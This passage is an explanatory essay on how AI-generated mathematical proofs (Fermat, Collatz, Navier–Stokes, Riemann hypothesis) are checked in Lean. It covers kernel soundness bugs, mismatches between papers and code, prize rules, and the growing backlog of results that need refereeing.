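Compiling Lean code means running it through Lean so that the kernel checks every proof. For a short proof, this takes seconds on a laptop. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Fermat proof, he put the files in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because unfamiliar code could in principle delete his files. His machine quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he could say nothing about the proof until he saw it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500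 gigabytes of memory. Anthropic says a full build on such a machine takes 5 hours and 52 minutes.

A theorem can remain unproved even when each piece of its proof compiles separately. The Claude agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform that breaks a large theorem into smaller ones and lets many agents prove them in parallel. It checks each proof on the assumption that the smaller theorems below it are true. That saves time, but it can let circular reasoning through. If the proof of theorem A relies on theorem B, and the proof of B relies on A, both compile but neither theorem has been proved.

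The platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved at 10 p.m. on August 17, 2026. About 25 minutes later, a Claude agent told the people following the project that the result was only "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, and a day later they built them as a single Lean project. Lean rejects circular dependencies between files, so the single build ruled out circular proofs. The build would also have failed if the final theorem had used `sorry` or an extra axiom.

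Code that compiles today may not compile with next year's version of Lean. When the team moved the Fermat proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, they had to change 26 percent of the proof files, and 19 percent needed individual repair. A journal or archive that accepts a formal proof should therefore store the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib with it.

### Does it prove the stated theorem?

Lean code can compile without proving the theorem a reader sees in it. A file that contains `sorry` still compiles, with a warning. Someone can also hide an extra axiom deep in a large project. Because Lean is a programming language, a file can also contain programs that change how Lean reads or displays the rest of the file.

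A screenshot of a check mark is poor evidence of a proof, because even the display can be wrong. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits showed Lean 4.33.1 putting blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The fault was outside the kernel, in a function that extracts parts of a text. The company found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and the Lean developers fixed it in version 4.34.0.

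A tool called comparator deals with most of these problems. The user supplies a short reference file that states the theorem. Comparator then checks that the submitted code proves exactly that statement and uses only the permitted axioms, and it runs the whole proof through the kernel again. Rute (2025) argued on Lean's community chat that if such a tool passed a proof with the wrong statement or a forbidden axiom, developers should treat this as seriously as a kernel bug.

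For the Fermat proof, the reference file used only Mathlib, and comparator accepted the result. Someone still has to read the reference file, because comparator cannot check whether it states the theorem that people have in mind. That means reading one line for Fermat and the 5,600 lines of definitions for the classification of finite simple groups.

### Does it depend on a bug in the kernel?

A proof assistant is unsound if it accepts a proof of a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so one bug that lets it accept such a proof can be enough to "prove" anything. Lean FRO claims on Lean's website that the kernel "guarantees absolute correctness", but people found several such bugs in 2026.

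The best documented case involved the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda. On August 1, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, published *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, which explained what had gone wrong.

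The bug was in how the kernel handled certain definitions. A Lean user can define a new kind of object by listing the ways to build one. A tree, for example, can be a node with a list of smaller trees attached, so the new type, tree, appears inside another type, list. To process such a definition, the kernel builds a temporary helper type. Some types have a parameter that none of their parts use. The kernel dropped such parameters when it built the helper type, so it never checked what the user had put there. Kumar's proof contained an invalid expression in that position and used it to derive a contradiction.

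Lean's ordinary input system would have rejected the expression, so a program could trigger the bug only by bypassing that system and sending the definition straight to the kernel. Mathematicians writing proofs in the normal way were very unlikely to do this by accident. De Moura describes the fault as a programming error, not a flaw in Lean's underlying theory.

Nanoda did not have this bug, but the older copy had a different one, which its developers had fixed a week earlier. Kumar's proof exploited both bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested that AI models had simply become good enough to find such bugs.

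On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix an hour later. The bug also affected lean4lean, which copies that part of the official kernel's design. The false proof also passed comparator, which relies on the official kernel, according to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected it.

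Other bugs turned up within weeks of this one. Patrick Hulin had found one a few days earlier with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, though it could not get past comparator, according to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reports that testing with AI revealed three more, which the developers fixed in September. At least one other bug let a false proof past both the official kernel and nanoda, according to Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference*. People have also found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*

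DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call this kind of problem regress, because the program that checks a proof must itself be checked. They count it among three basic weaknesses of machine-checked mathematics, along with specification (stating the right theorem) and utility. The check is still useful despite the regress. A false theorem can pass two independent kernels only if its proof exploits a bug in each or a bug they share. Each fix makes that harder, and anyone can run an old proof through the repaired checkers.

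The Collatz case also compares well with human checking. The fix came three days after Kumar's false proof, whereas Voevodsky went on believing a false theorem for 15 years after Simpson posted an argument against it. The comparison somewhat overstates Lean's advantage, because a refutation of the Collatz conjecture was bound to attract attention, and a similar trick in an obscure paper might go unnoticed for longer.

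The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes theorems that Lean has verified, but regards this belief as basically an appeal to authority because it does not come from studying the proof (*Human skepticism and formal verification*, Proofs and Prompts, 2026). That is fair, but most specialists who accept a long proof are also trusting someone else's check. With Lean, they can at least repeat the check themselves if they have a large enough computer.

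A practical rule for important results from an untrusted source is to run comparator and then a current independent checker. Anthropic ran both on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the independent checker, nanoda, accepted every part of it. Lean FRO plans to add simple commands for outside checking so that ordinary users do it routinely.

### When the paper and the code differ

Autoformalization is the use of AI to translate ordinary mathematical text into a proof assistant's language. Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two goals that people often confuse: getting any proof of a given theorem that compiles, and translating a whole text faithfully, so that each definition, statement and argument in the code corresponds to one in the text. The proof assistant Lean can confirm that the first goal has been met, but not the second, because it has no access to the original text.

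The cubic inequality described earlier shows that a computer-checked proof can be correct even when the written proof it came from is wrong. ChatGPT-6 corrected the bad proof because the user had asked for code that compiled, and the wrong factors would have failed. In another test by Bastounis and colleagues, ChatGPT-6 replaced a correct proof with a different one. The theorem states that if a table of numbers A is symmetric, meaning that the entry aᵢⱼ in row i and column j always equals aⱼᵢ, then the trace of A², the sum of its diagonal entries, is never negative. The written proof first changes coordinates so that every entry off the diagonal is 0. ChatGPT-6 skipped that step and noted that the trace is the sum of aᵢⱼ × aⱼᵢ, which by symmetry is a sum of squares. This proof is valid, but it doesn't check the change of coordinates in the original.

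The same thing happened on a larger scale with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, where one estimate requires four extra derivatives in the paper and five in the code. The estimate concerns an equation of the form Nφ = F, where F is known and N is a combination of derivatives. It bounds the first m derivatives of φ in terms of the derivatives of F. Both functions can be broken into waves, each with a frequency k that is a pair of whole numbers, and the bound holds if the sizes of the waves add up to something finite:

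1. If F has m + 4 derivatives under control, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|^(m + 4).
2. Solving for φ can make each wave larger by a factor of about |k|.
3. Taking m derivatives of φ adds a factor of |k|^m.
4. The waves that remain shrink like 1/|k|³.

The number of frequencies at distance about R from zero grows in proportion to R, so their total contribution is about R × 1/R³ = 1/R². These contributions have a finite sum, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean code instead uses a ready-made result in which the remaining waves shrink like 1/|k|⁴, which takes a fifth derivative.

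The paper's stronger, four-derivative estimate therefore looks right, but Lean has checked only the weaker, five-derivative one. A mathematician can rely on the Lean proof to cite both the main Navier–Stokes theorem and the five-derivative estimate. A human still needs to check the four-derivative estimate and any other part of the written argument that differs from the code. Bastounis and colleagues found another such difference in a bound on pressure, where the code uses a different formula and a different argument.

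They also argue that no computer program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is harder than any problem a computer can solve in general. This doesn't rule out a faithful translation of a particular paper, especially if its authors can say what they meant.

Sometimes the code departs from the text because the text is wrong. Axiom's team had to deviate from the published proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 34 noteworthy places. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. According to Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, proves the theorem by another route, and an accompanying paper explains the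 problem. As with the Kepler conjecture, the formal proof settled the theorem without confirming the original text. Here, though, the team recorded the differences, which group theorists can use to correct the literature.

A mismatch matters more when it affects the main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical papers, and Buzzard counts 290 results that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, or 13 percent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard considers that result impressive, but the code contains no proof of the conjecture.

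OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who sees Lean code beside a paper may assume that it does. For these 38 or so results, the main theorem depends on the written proof alone. Buzzard adds that nobody has yet answered all four questions for many of the other papers, though he has no reason to expect them to fail.

According to Cole (2026), in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update*, computer scientist Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich ran a wider audit that covered work by OpenAI and Axiom and 29 other AI-assisted proofs. In several cases, the paper described one method and the code used another. The group then built HumanLean, a system meant to produce code that people can compare with the paper. It sets out the assumptions and the results a paper borrows from elsewhere. The group used it on nine papers, and human reviewers found no mismatches.

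Nine papers are too few to show how reliable HumanLean is. A system that produced a mismatch in 13 percent of papers, the rate at which OpenAI's code misses the main theorem, would still produce no mismatches in nine papers about 28 percent of the time. A test on a hundred papers, with reviewers from outside the group, would be much more informative.

De Moura doubts that another AI tool would solve the problem. He thinks "mistakes in stating problems are serious", while a difference in method is less worrying if the proof still holds. This is right for anyone who only needs to know that the theorem is true, such as an engineer who wants to use it. A journal has more to check because it also publishes the argument, and later authors may borrow a lemma that is in the paper but that Lean has never checked.

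## Proofs certified before anyone understands them

Readers of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release could compare the code with a paper, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came only as code. Lean users confirmed within a day that the proof was correct. Two weeks later, mathematicians were still trying to work out why it works.

### From a four-page note to a certified theorem

The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to values of s for which the sum has no finite value. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its zeros, apart from a well-understood set, have real part 1/2. The zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given value differs from the standard estimate. There are 78,498 primes below 1 million, for example, and the estimate is about 78,628. Riemann's hypothesis implies that this estimate is off by at most about 550. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed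 Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a four-page note announcing a proof found with Claude. The note describes the mathematics only in fragments. The proof was an archive of 175,187 Lean files containing about 17 million lines of code and no comments. Alpöge and Claude had also drafted a prose version, but it was more than 250,000 pages long and Alpöge chose not to publish it. Reading it at 20 pages a day would take 34 years. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

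The archive proves the Riemann hypothesis and four theorems that extend it to Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and govern primes in sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37. Maier points out that mathematicians often use "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" for wider families of functions, which these theorems do not cover.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that dozens of people had compiled the archive by the next day. The communities expressed "full confidence" in the proof and reported that it met all four of Buzzard's criteria.

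They could settle the meaning of the theorem quickly because experts had coded it before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added the zeta function and the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib. Even this short statement needed care, because the zeta function has no value at s = 1, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) reports that Buzzard and another mathematician noticed that an early version depended on the value Lean happened to assign there. If that value had been 0, the point would have counted as a zero off the critical line, and the coded hypothesis would have been false. Loeffler and Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current version excludes the point anyway.

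Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate set of checks. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel accepted every file, and nanoda, an independent kernel, accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems behind the results. Rubinstein ran the checks with Claude Code, another Anthropic product, but the kernels determined the results, and he published his scripts so that others could repeat the checks.

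The size of the archive slowed the most demanding checks. Maier reports that Buzzard was still waiting for the official comparator run to finish on the morning of November 22. On November 25, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a new proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 1 percent of the original length. Comparator and six kernels accepted it by the next day, after a five-hour run. Sernau warned that no mathematician had read it through.

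### What people could explain two weeks later

Alpöge's argument builds on Sergei Stepanov's method for counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. The method uses the fact that a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, counting repeats. So if every solution is a root repeated ten times of a nonzero polynomial of degree 100, there are at most ten solutions.

Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to vanishing several times over. According to Alpöge, Claude's decisive idea was to imitate this vanishing with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over primes up to X, the chain has about √X lifts.

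Naskręcki (2026), in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, maps the whole argument. In simplified form it runs as follows:

1. Take a weighted count of the primes up to x and subtract its expected value.
2. A zero with real part β greater than 1/2 would make this difference swing above and below zero by about x^β.
3. For any small ε, the theta lifts and other tools give a combination of such differences that stays below x^(1/2 + 9ε) on long stretches, from Y to Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large Y.
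4. Swings of size x^β would break through that ceiling, so no such zero exists.
5. The zeros are symmetric about the line with real part 1/2, so none lies on the other side either.

Nearly all the difficulty is in proving the ceiling, and the first readable accounts did not prove it. Rubinstein's guide, written with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by November 22. It derives the hypothesis from an inequality of this kind and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves the key arithmetic bound unproved. On November 24, three other mathematicians proposed a Polymath project, an open online collaboration, with a readable proof as one of its goals.

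Other AI-assisted proofs were further along. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three results released that day by how well people had digested them, starting with the most digested:

1. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved that the equations for a frictionless fluid can break down with no outside force. They wrote a proof that people can read.
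2. Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the same for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. Their strategy is clear: compute an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies near it. The paper still needs a proper rewrite.
3. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed only in Lean.

All three came with Lean code, so the ranking doesn't reflect how certain the theorems are. It also doesn't separate human work from AI work. A month earlier, an AI system had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that rules out zeros in part of the region where Riemann's conjecture forbids them. Human experts had already unpacked that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

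A readable proof can also be unreliable. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI. Torres reports that Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had already spent months on the draft, but readers using AI models told Vakil of problems in it within about eight hours.

### What the Clay Mathematics Institute requires

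The rules of the Clay Mathematics Institute allow it to award a Millennium Prize "if and only if" a proposed solution meets four conditions:

- It "has been published by a Qualifying Outlet".
- "[A]t least two (2) years have elapsed since publication".
- It "has achieved general acceptance in the global mathematics community".
- It "has satisfactorily answered the questions raised by the Problem's official description".

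A qualifying outlet is normally a refereed journal of worldwide repute, with named editors and a published refereeing process. An archive on Alpöge's own website does not meet that standard, so the two-year wait has not begun. If a journal published the proof at the end of 2027, the institute could not award the prize before the end of 2029. After the wait, a committee of at least three people, including two experts, would still have to examine the solution before any award.

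The institute may "relax or remove" its conditions on the publication outlet if experts advise "that a published solution is likely to be correct". The Lean checks should make that advice easy to give. But this clause does not waive the requirement of general acceptance or shorten the wait, during which the solution "must survive rigorous examination by the global mathematics community".

After OpenAI's announcement in September, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the evaluation process as "deliberately unhurried". In its December 4 statement on the Riemann hypothesis, the institute predicted an "arduous" journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding". The rules do not specify what acceptance must be based on, but the December statement ties it to understanding as well as correctness.

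Acceptance may no longer depend on understanding. Torres reports that Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine predicted mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it, if the Lean code held up. If number theorists start building on the theorem next year, it will have general acceptance in the ordinary sense while its proof remains obscure. The institute could still wait, because it decides "in its sole discretion" what counts as acceptance.

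Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who writes about the history of refereeing, considers the rules out of date for problems like this one. He argues that acceptance had to build slowly because nobody could check correctness directly, but that a kernel can now check any proof of a problem that experts have already stated in code. This is a good argument against making a prize committee wait to find out whether the theorem is true. It is a weaker argument against waiting for an explanation, since the institute says it chose the problems partly to push mathematicians toward new structures and methods.

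### Proof as a social process

In 1979, when many computer scientists hoped to prove programs correct by machine, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that formal proofs could not earn the kind of confidence people have in theorems. DeMillo and Lipton returned to the argument in November 2026, after OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts. It has four steps:

1. People come to believe a theorem by reading its proof, criticizing it, simplifying it and using it.
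2. This work takes human attention, which is scarce.
3. A machine-written formal proof doesn't explain why it takes the route it does, so people cannot do this work on it.
4. A theorem with only such a proof has therefore not become part of mathematical knowledge, whatever a kernel reports.

DeMillo and Lipton conclude that an unreadable machine proof "fails to function as a proof at all".

The first step treats finding errors and absorbing ideas as one job. In 1979 readers had to do both, and they sometimes missed errors. Voevodsky's faulty lemma, for example, survived years of seminars. A proof assistant's kernel now finds errors far more thoroughly, but people still have to absorb the ideas. The third step is too pessimistic, because Sernau's version appeared five days after the original and people had begun writing guides before that.

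Fukui agrees that accepting a proof is a social process but thinks the work involved has changed. People used to look for gaps in a finished proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, they agreed on the formal statement years in advance, then ran the checks and compared results, none of which required anyone to follow the proof.

DeMillo and Lipton also object that even a perfect check provides only one bit of information, "verified" or "not verified". They add that research based on an unproved conjecture stays valid whether or not the conjecture is true. This is true of a theorem of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis holds, then X", but nobody can rely on X itself until someone proves the hypothesis.

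Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers is a practical example. The test picks a smaller number, called a base, and runs a quick calculation that every prime passes. Composite numbers fail for most bases, but a program that tries only a few may miss those bases. Eric Bach proved in 1990 that, if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions, every odd composite number n fails for some base below 2(ln n)². Under that hypothesis, a program needs to try at most about 106,000 bases to test a 100-digit number.

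Until November 2026 that guarantee rested on an assumption. Now a programmer can rely on it without knowing what a theta lift is, but still depends on Bach's own proof, which went through ordinary refereeing. This change matters little in practice because other methods could already prove that a number is prime, but many other results also no longer depend on an assumption.

DeMillo and Lipton challenge AI developers to choose one theorem, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and send someone who can answer the audience's questions. This would be a good test of whether anyone understands a proof. By his own account, Alpöge could not have explained his whole proof in November, but answering questions badly would have been no reason to doubt the theorem.

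### Proofs that nobody can survey

Appel and Haken's computer proof of the four color theorem raised a different worry. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko started from the premise that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can check every step. Nobody can do this for the computer's part of Appel and Haken's proof. People believe that part because experience has led them to trust the machine and its program. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem has let experimental evidence into mathematics.

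Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied in 1980 that surveying is a way of checking proofs and not part of what a proof is. On this view, a computer gives people a new way to check proofs without changing the concept of proof.

One can also accept Tymoczko's conclusion and lose very little. A person who surveys a long proof relies on memory and concentration, which are known to fail, and no single person surveyed the 10,000 pages behind the classification of finite simple groups. The experimental evidence for the Riemann hypothesis is much better, because many people ran several independently written checkers on different machines and got the same answer. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, two of those checkers, con-leche and con-ron, are also formally guaranteed never to accept a false proof if set theory is sound. Anyone who relies on them still has to trust set theory and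 the computer that runs them, but little else.

Surveyability is also a matter of degree, and it can change quickly. Nobody will ever read Alpöge's 17 million lines, but a team could plausibly read Sernau's 76,000, or the edition of about 300,000 lines that he laid out for readers.

### Understanding as the product of mathematics

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the Fields medalist William Thurston argued that the work of mathematicians is to produce human understanding. If so, a proof is valuable for what people learn from it, and one that nobody has learned from has not yet served its purpose, even if the theorem is true.

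Early in his career, Thurston proved a series of powerful theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Within a few years, most people had left the field. They thought he was close to finishing it, and newcomers found little in his papers to build on.

On September 3, while the Navier–Stokes problem was still open, Tao (2026) expressed a similar fear about it. Engineers already model fluids well, so a solution would change little in practice. The problem mattered more as a source of new mathematics. He warned that a mostly AI-generated solution might appear in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances".

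Thurston's argument is persuasive about what mathematicians should value, but it is not a reason to avoid using a certified theorem. A certificate can even make a proof easier to understand. Readers of Alpöge's proof know in advance that the argument works, unlike the critics whom Mochizuki wanted to study his theory.

Fukui calls the gap between a certified proof and an explained one an "understanding debt", and notes that universities and journals give little credit for explaining proofs. People began trying to understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis anyway. When the number theorist Jack Thorne spoke about it in Cambridge, the audience nearly overflowed the lecture theater, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. But the hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Most of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts will attract far fewer volunteers,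 and some may never be read carefully.

### Which decisions need understanding

A mathematician who wants to delete the words "assuming the Riemann hypothesis" from a theorem needs to know only that the hypothesis is true. The same goes for a programmer who uses Miller's test, or a funder deciding whether to keep paying for a search for zeros off the critical line. They can act as soon as the checks have passed, provided the certified theorem is the one they need. Papers that assume the hypothesis for wider families of L-functions still rest on an assumption.

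A lecturer can state and use the theorem as soon as proof-checking kernels accept its proof. Teaching the proof has to wait until someone understands it, because a student who asks why the theorem holds deserves an explanation, not just confirmation that the proof was checked.

Extending the method also takes understanding, though perhaps not human understanding, since Claude proposed the decisive step here and might find the next one too. So far, however, Claude has needed expert direction on this problem. Torres cites Kakaes's account of months of repeated work guided by Alpöge, in contrast to OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Anyone guiding the next attempt will have to know which parts of the argument are specific to Dirichlet L-functions.

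Credit depends on knowing which ideas made the proof work and where they came from. The original archive is a poor guide to this, since Sernau's version proves the same theorems with less than 1 percent of the code. The Clay Mathematics Institute also has to weigh how much a solution relies on earlier work, which nobody can judge without following the argument. Some of the credit may belong to people who explain the proof later. DeMillo and Lipton point out that mathematicians greatly honored Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg's elementary proof of the prime number theorem, which came half a century after the first proof.

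Whether to delay a prize depends on its purpose. The Clay Mathematics Institute wants to reward work that deepens human understanding. Its delay does little harm except to the possible winners, because everyone else can already use the theorem. A prize for the correct answer alone could have been awarded on November 26, when the shorter proof passed all six kernels.

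## When claims arrive faster than experts can check them

In November 2026, dozens of people compiled Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day of its release. Most new results attract no one to check them, and the number of new results is growing quickly. Achim (2026) reports in *The Verification Bottleneck* that the publisher Elsevier received about 3.5 million manuscripts in 2024 and more than 4.2 million in 2025, a rise of roughly 20 percent. Springer Nature's submissions rose by more than 30 percent in 2025, to 3.1 million. For much of the twentieth century, scientific publishing grew by 4 to 6 percent a year.

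### How a backlog grows

A field's checking capacity is the expert and machine effort available to examine new claims in a given time. Suppose claims arrive at rate a and the field checks them at a lower rate c. After time t, the queue holds (a − c)t claims, so a new claim has to wait (a − c)t/c while the field checks the ones ahead of it.

For example, a field might receive 120 papers a month and check 100. After a year, 240 papers are waiting, and a new one waits 2.4 months. After five years, 1,200 are waiting, and a new one waits a year.

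The delay grows faster if submissions keep rising. Suppose a field has no queue, receives 100 papers a year, and can check at most 100. If submissions then rise by 20 percent a year, the field receives 120 papers in the first year and 249 in the fifth. By the end of that year, about 393 papers are waiting, which is nearly four years of work.

Checking capacity may be close to flat. Achim cites data from a major submission system, where the share of review invitations that people accepted fell from 43 percent in 2018 to 22 percent in 2024. The number of invitations more than doubled over about the same period, which was enough to offset the lower acceptance rate, so reviewers were probably doing at least as much work as before.

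The formula assumes that experts take claims in order, but they usually pick the ones that interest them. They may check a famous result thoroughly within a day and never check an obscure one. A calculated wait of four years therefore means in practice that many papers will go unread.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

The largest test of checking capacity so far came on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, treat each group as one problem and report that OpenAI considered 63 percent of the 372 fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27 percent.

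OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. For 372 results, that comes to about 1,100 hours, and many copies of a model can run at once. If a referee needed 20 hours for each manuscript, the 722 manuscripts would take one person about seven years of full-time work. The 20 hours is a guess, and surely too low for some manuscripts, since one is 199 pages long.

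Lean code can save referees much of this work, but most of the manuscripts have none. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), OpenAI said it had formalized 300 main results from the 719 manuscripts that remained after it withdrew three, or about 42 percent. Buzzard counts about 250, or 35 percent of the manuscripts, after excluding results whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. The other 470 or so depend on written proofs that somebody has to read.

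OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues," as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to 188 of the papers. The company's earlier and much smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, was easier for readers to check because it came with Lean code for every result. OpenAI estimated that finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000.

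Mathematicians disagreed about who should do the checking. A campaign group whose Chinese name translates as the Human Mathematics Association said mathematicians had not asked for this work, and called the release a display of power. Tao shared the group's statement, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). OpenAI has promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programs to help people understand the major results, but its announcement includes no offer to pay for refereeing.

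### How one sign error brought down three papers

A single sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One was about a special case of the Hodge conjecture.

A sign error is a plus where there should be a minus, or the reverse. It can be harmless, but it ruins an argument that needs two quantities to cancel. If A and B are equal, A − B is zero, but A + B is 2A. In OpenAI's case, the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used, so those two would have failed even if every other step had been correct.

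A paper that depends on other unchecked papers is less reliable than it looks on its own. One of the most important manuscripts in the collection is about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can tell if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof relies on two other new papers in the collection, and Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10 that nobody had yet confirmed either. If each of the three papers independently had a 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 86 percent.

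Depending on a shared paper is much less of a problem when that paper has a formal proof. Four other papers in the collection cite the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which has Lean code. The code states the theorem in nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so people can check the statement quickly. Experts with little time should start with the unformalized papers that the most other papers depend on.

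OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts. According to 金融界, the company repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and dependencies, and replaced an outdated citation. A spokesperson called the process iterative and said the company fixes errors where it can and otherwise withdraws the paper.

Three of the 722 papers were withdrawn, or about 0.4 percent. This counts only papers in which someone had found a fatal error within a day, and most of the papers had hardly been read, so the real error rate could be much higher.

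### AI models as referees

AI can also help check claims. In a study for MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics, researchers asked GPT-6.1 Sol to extract the main theorems from arXiv papers and look for counterexamples, then had each counterexample checked and graded by severity. Tim Gehrunger, one of the researchers, describes the results in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

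| Papers posted | Number of papers | No counterexample | Clear intent, but a literal gap | Error with a simple repair | Major error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 to July 2026 | 656 | 35.7% | 27.9% | 30.5% | 5.9% |
| August to September 2026 | 137 | 60.6% | 21.9% | 16.1% | 1.5% |

A major error is one that requires reworking a central claim. The model flagged major errors in about 39 of the earlier papers but only two of the later ones. At the earlier rate, about eight of the later papers would have been flagged, and there would be only about a 1 percent chance of seeing two or fewer. So the rate probably fell, but two papers are too few to show by how much.

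The method also misses flawed proofs of true theorems, because a true theorem has no counterexample to find. Kempe's flawed proof of the four color theorem would have passed this test. The share of papers with seriously flawed proofs could therefore be well above 6 percent.

Gehrunger thinks the drop most likely happened because authors had begun running AI checks themselves and fixing what they found. Many colleagues told him privately that they now do this before posting a paper, and he recommends it to everyone. One commenter replied that an author who does so can "get buckmastered", referring to Tristan Buckmaster's dispute with OpenAI over credit for work on the Navier–Stokes problem. Authors who worry about this could use a model that runs on their own computers.

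Readers using AI models found problems in Masullo's 940-page draft within about eight hours. But finding an error is much easier than establishing that there are none. Once a model points to a bad step, a specialist can examine that step without reading the rest of the draft. If the models had found nothing, someone would still have had to read the whole draft.

AI referees therefore speed up rejection more than acceptance. Suppose a model catches major errors in 6 percent of submissions in the field that receives 120 papers a month and checks 100. If the editor returns those papers at once, that removes about seven a month, so the queue still grows, but by 13 papers a month instead of 20.

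An expert still has to check a proof that comes without Lean code. First Proof is a challenge in which mathematicians set research problems they have already solved. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems in the first round and published its attempts. OpenAI noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review." eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* credits the model with solving five. By that count, a reader who could not judge the proofs would have had about an even chance of picking a correct one.

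Models have improved too much since February for that figure to apply to OpenAI's October papers. The First Proof experts also had the advantage of already knowing a solution to each problem, while a referee of the October papers usually has nothing to compare the proof with.

### Whether AI referees miss what AI authors miss

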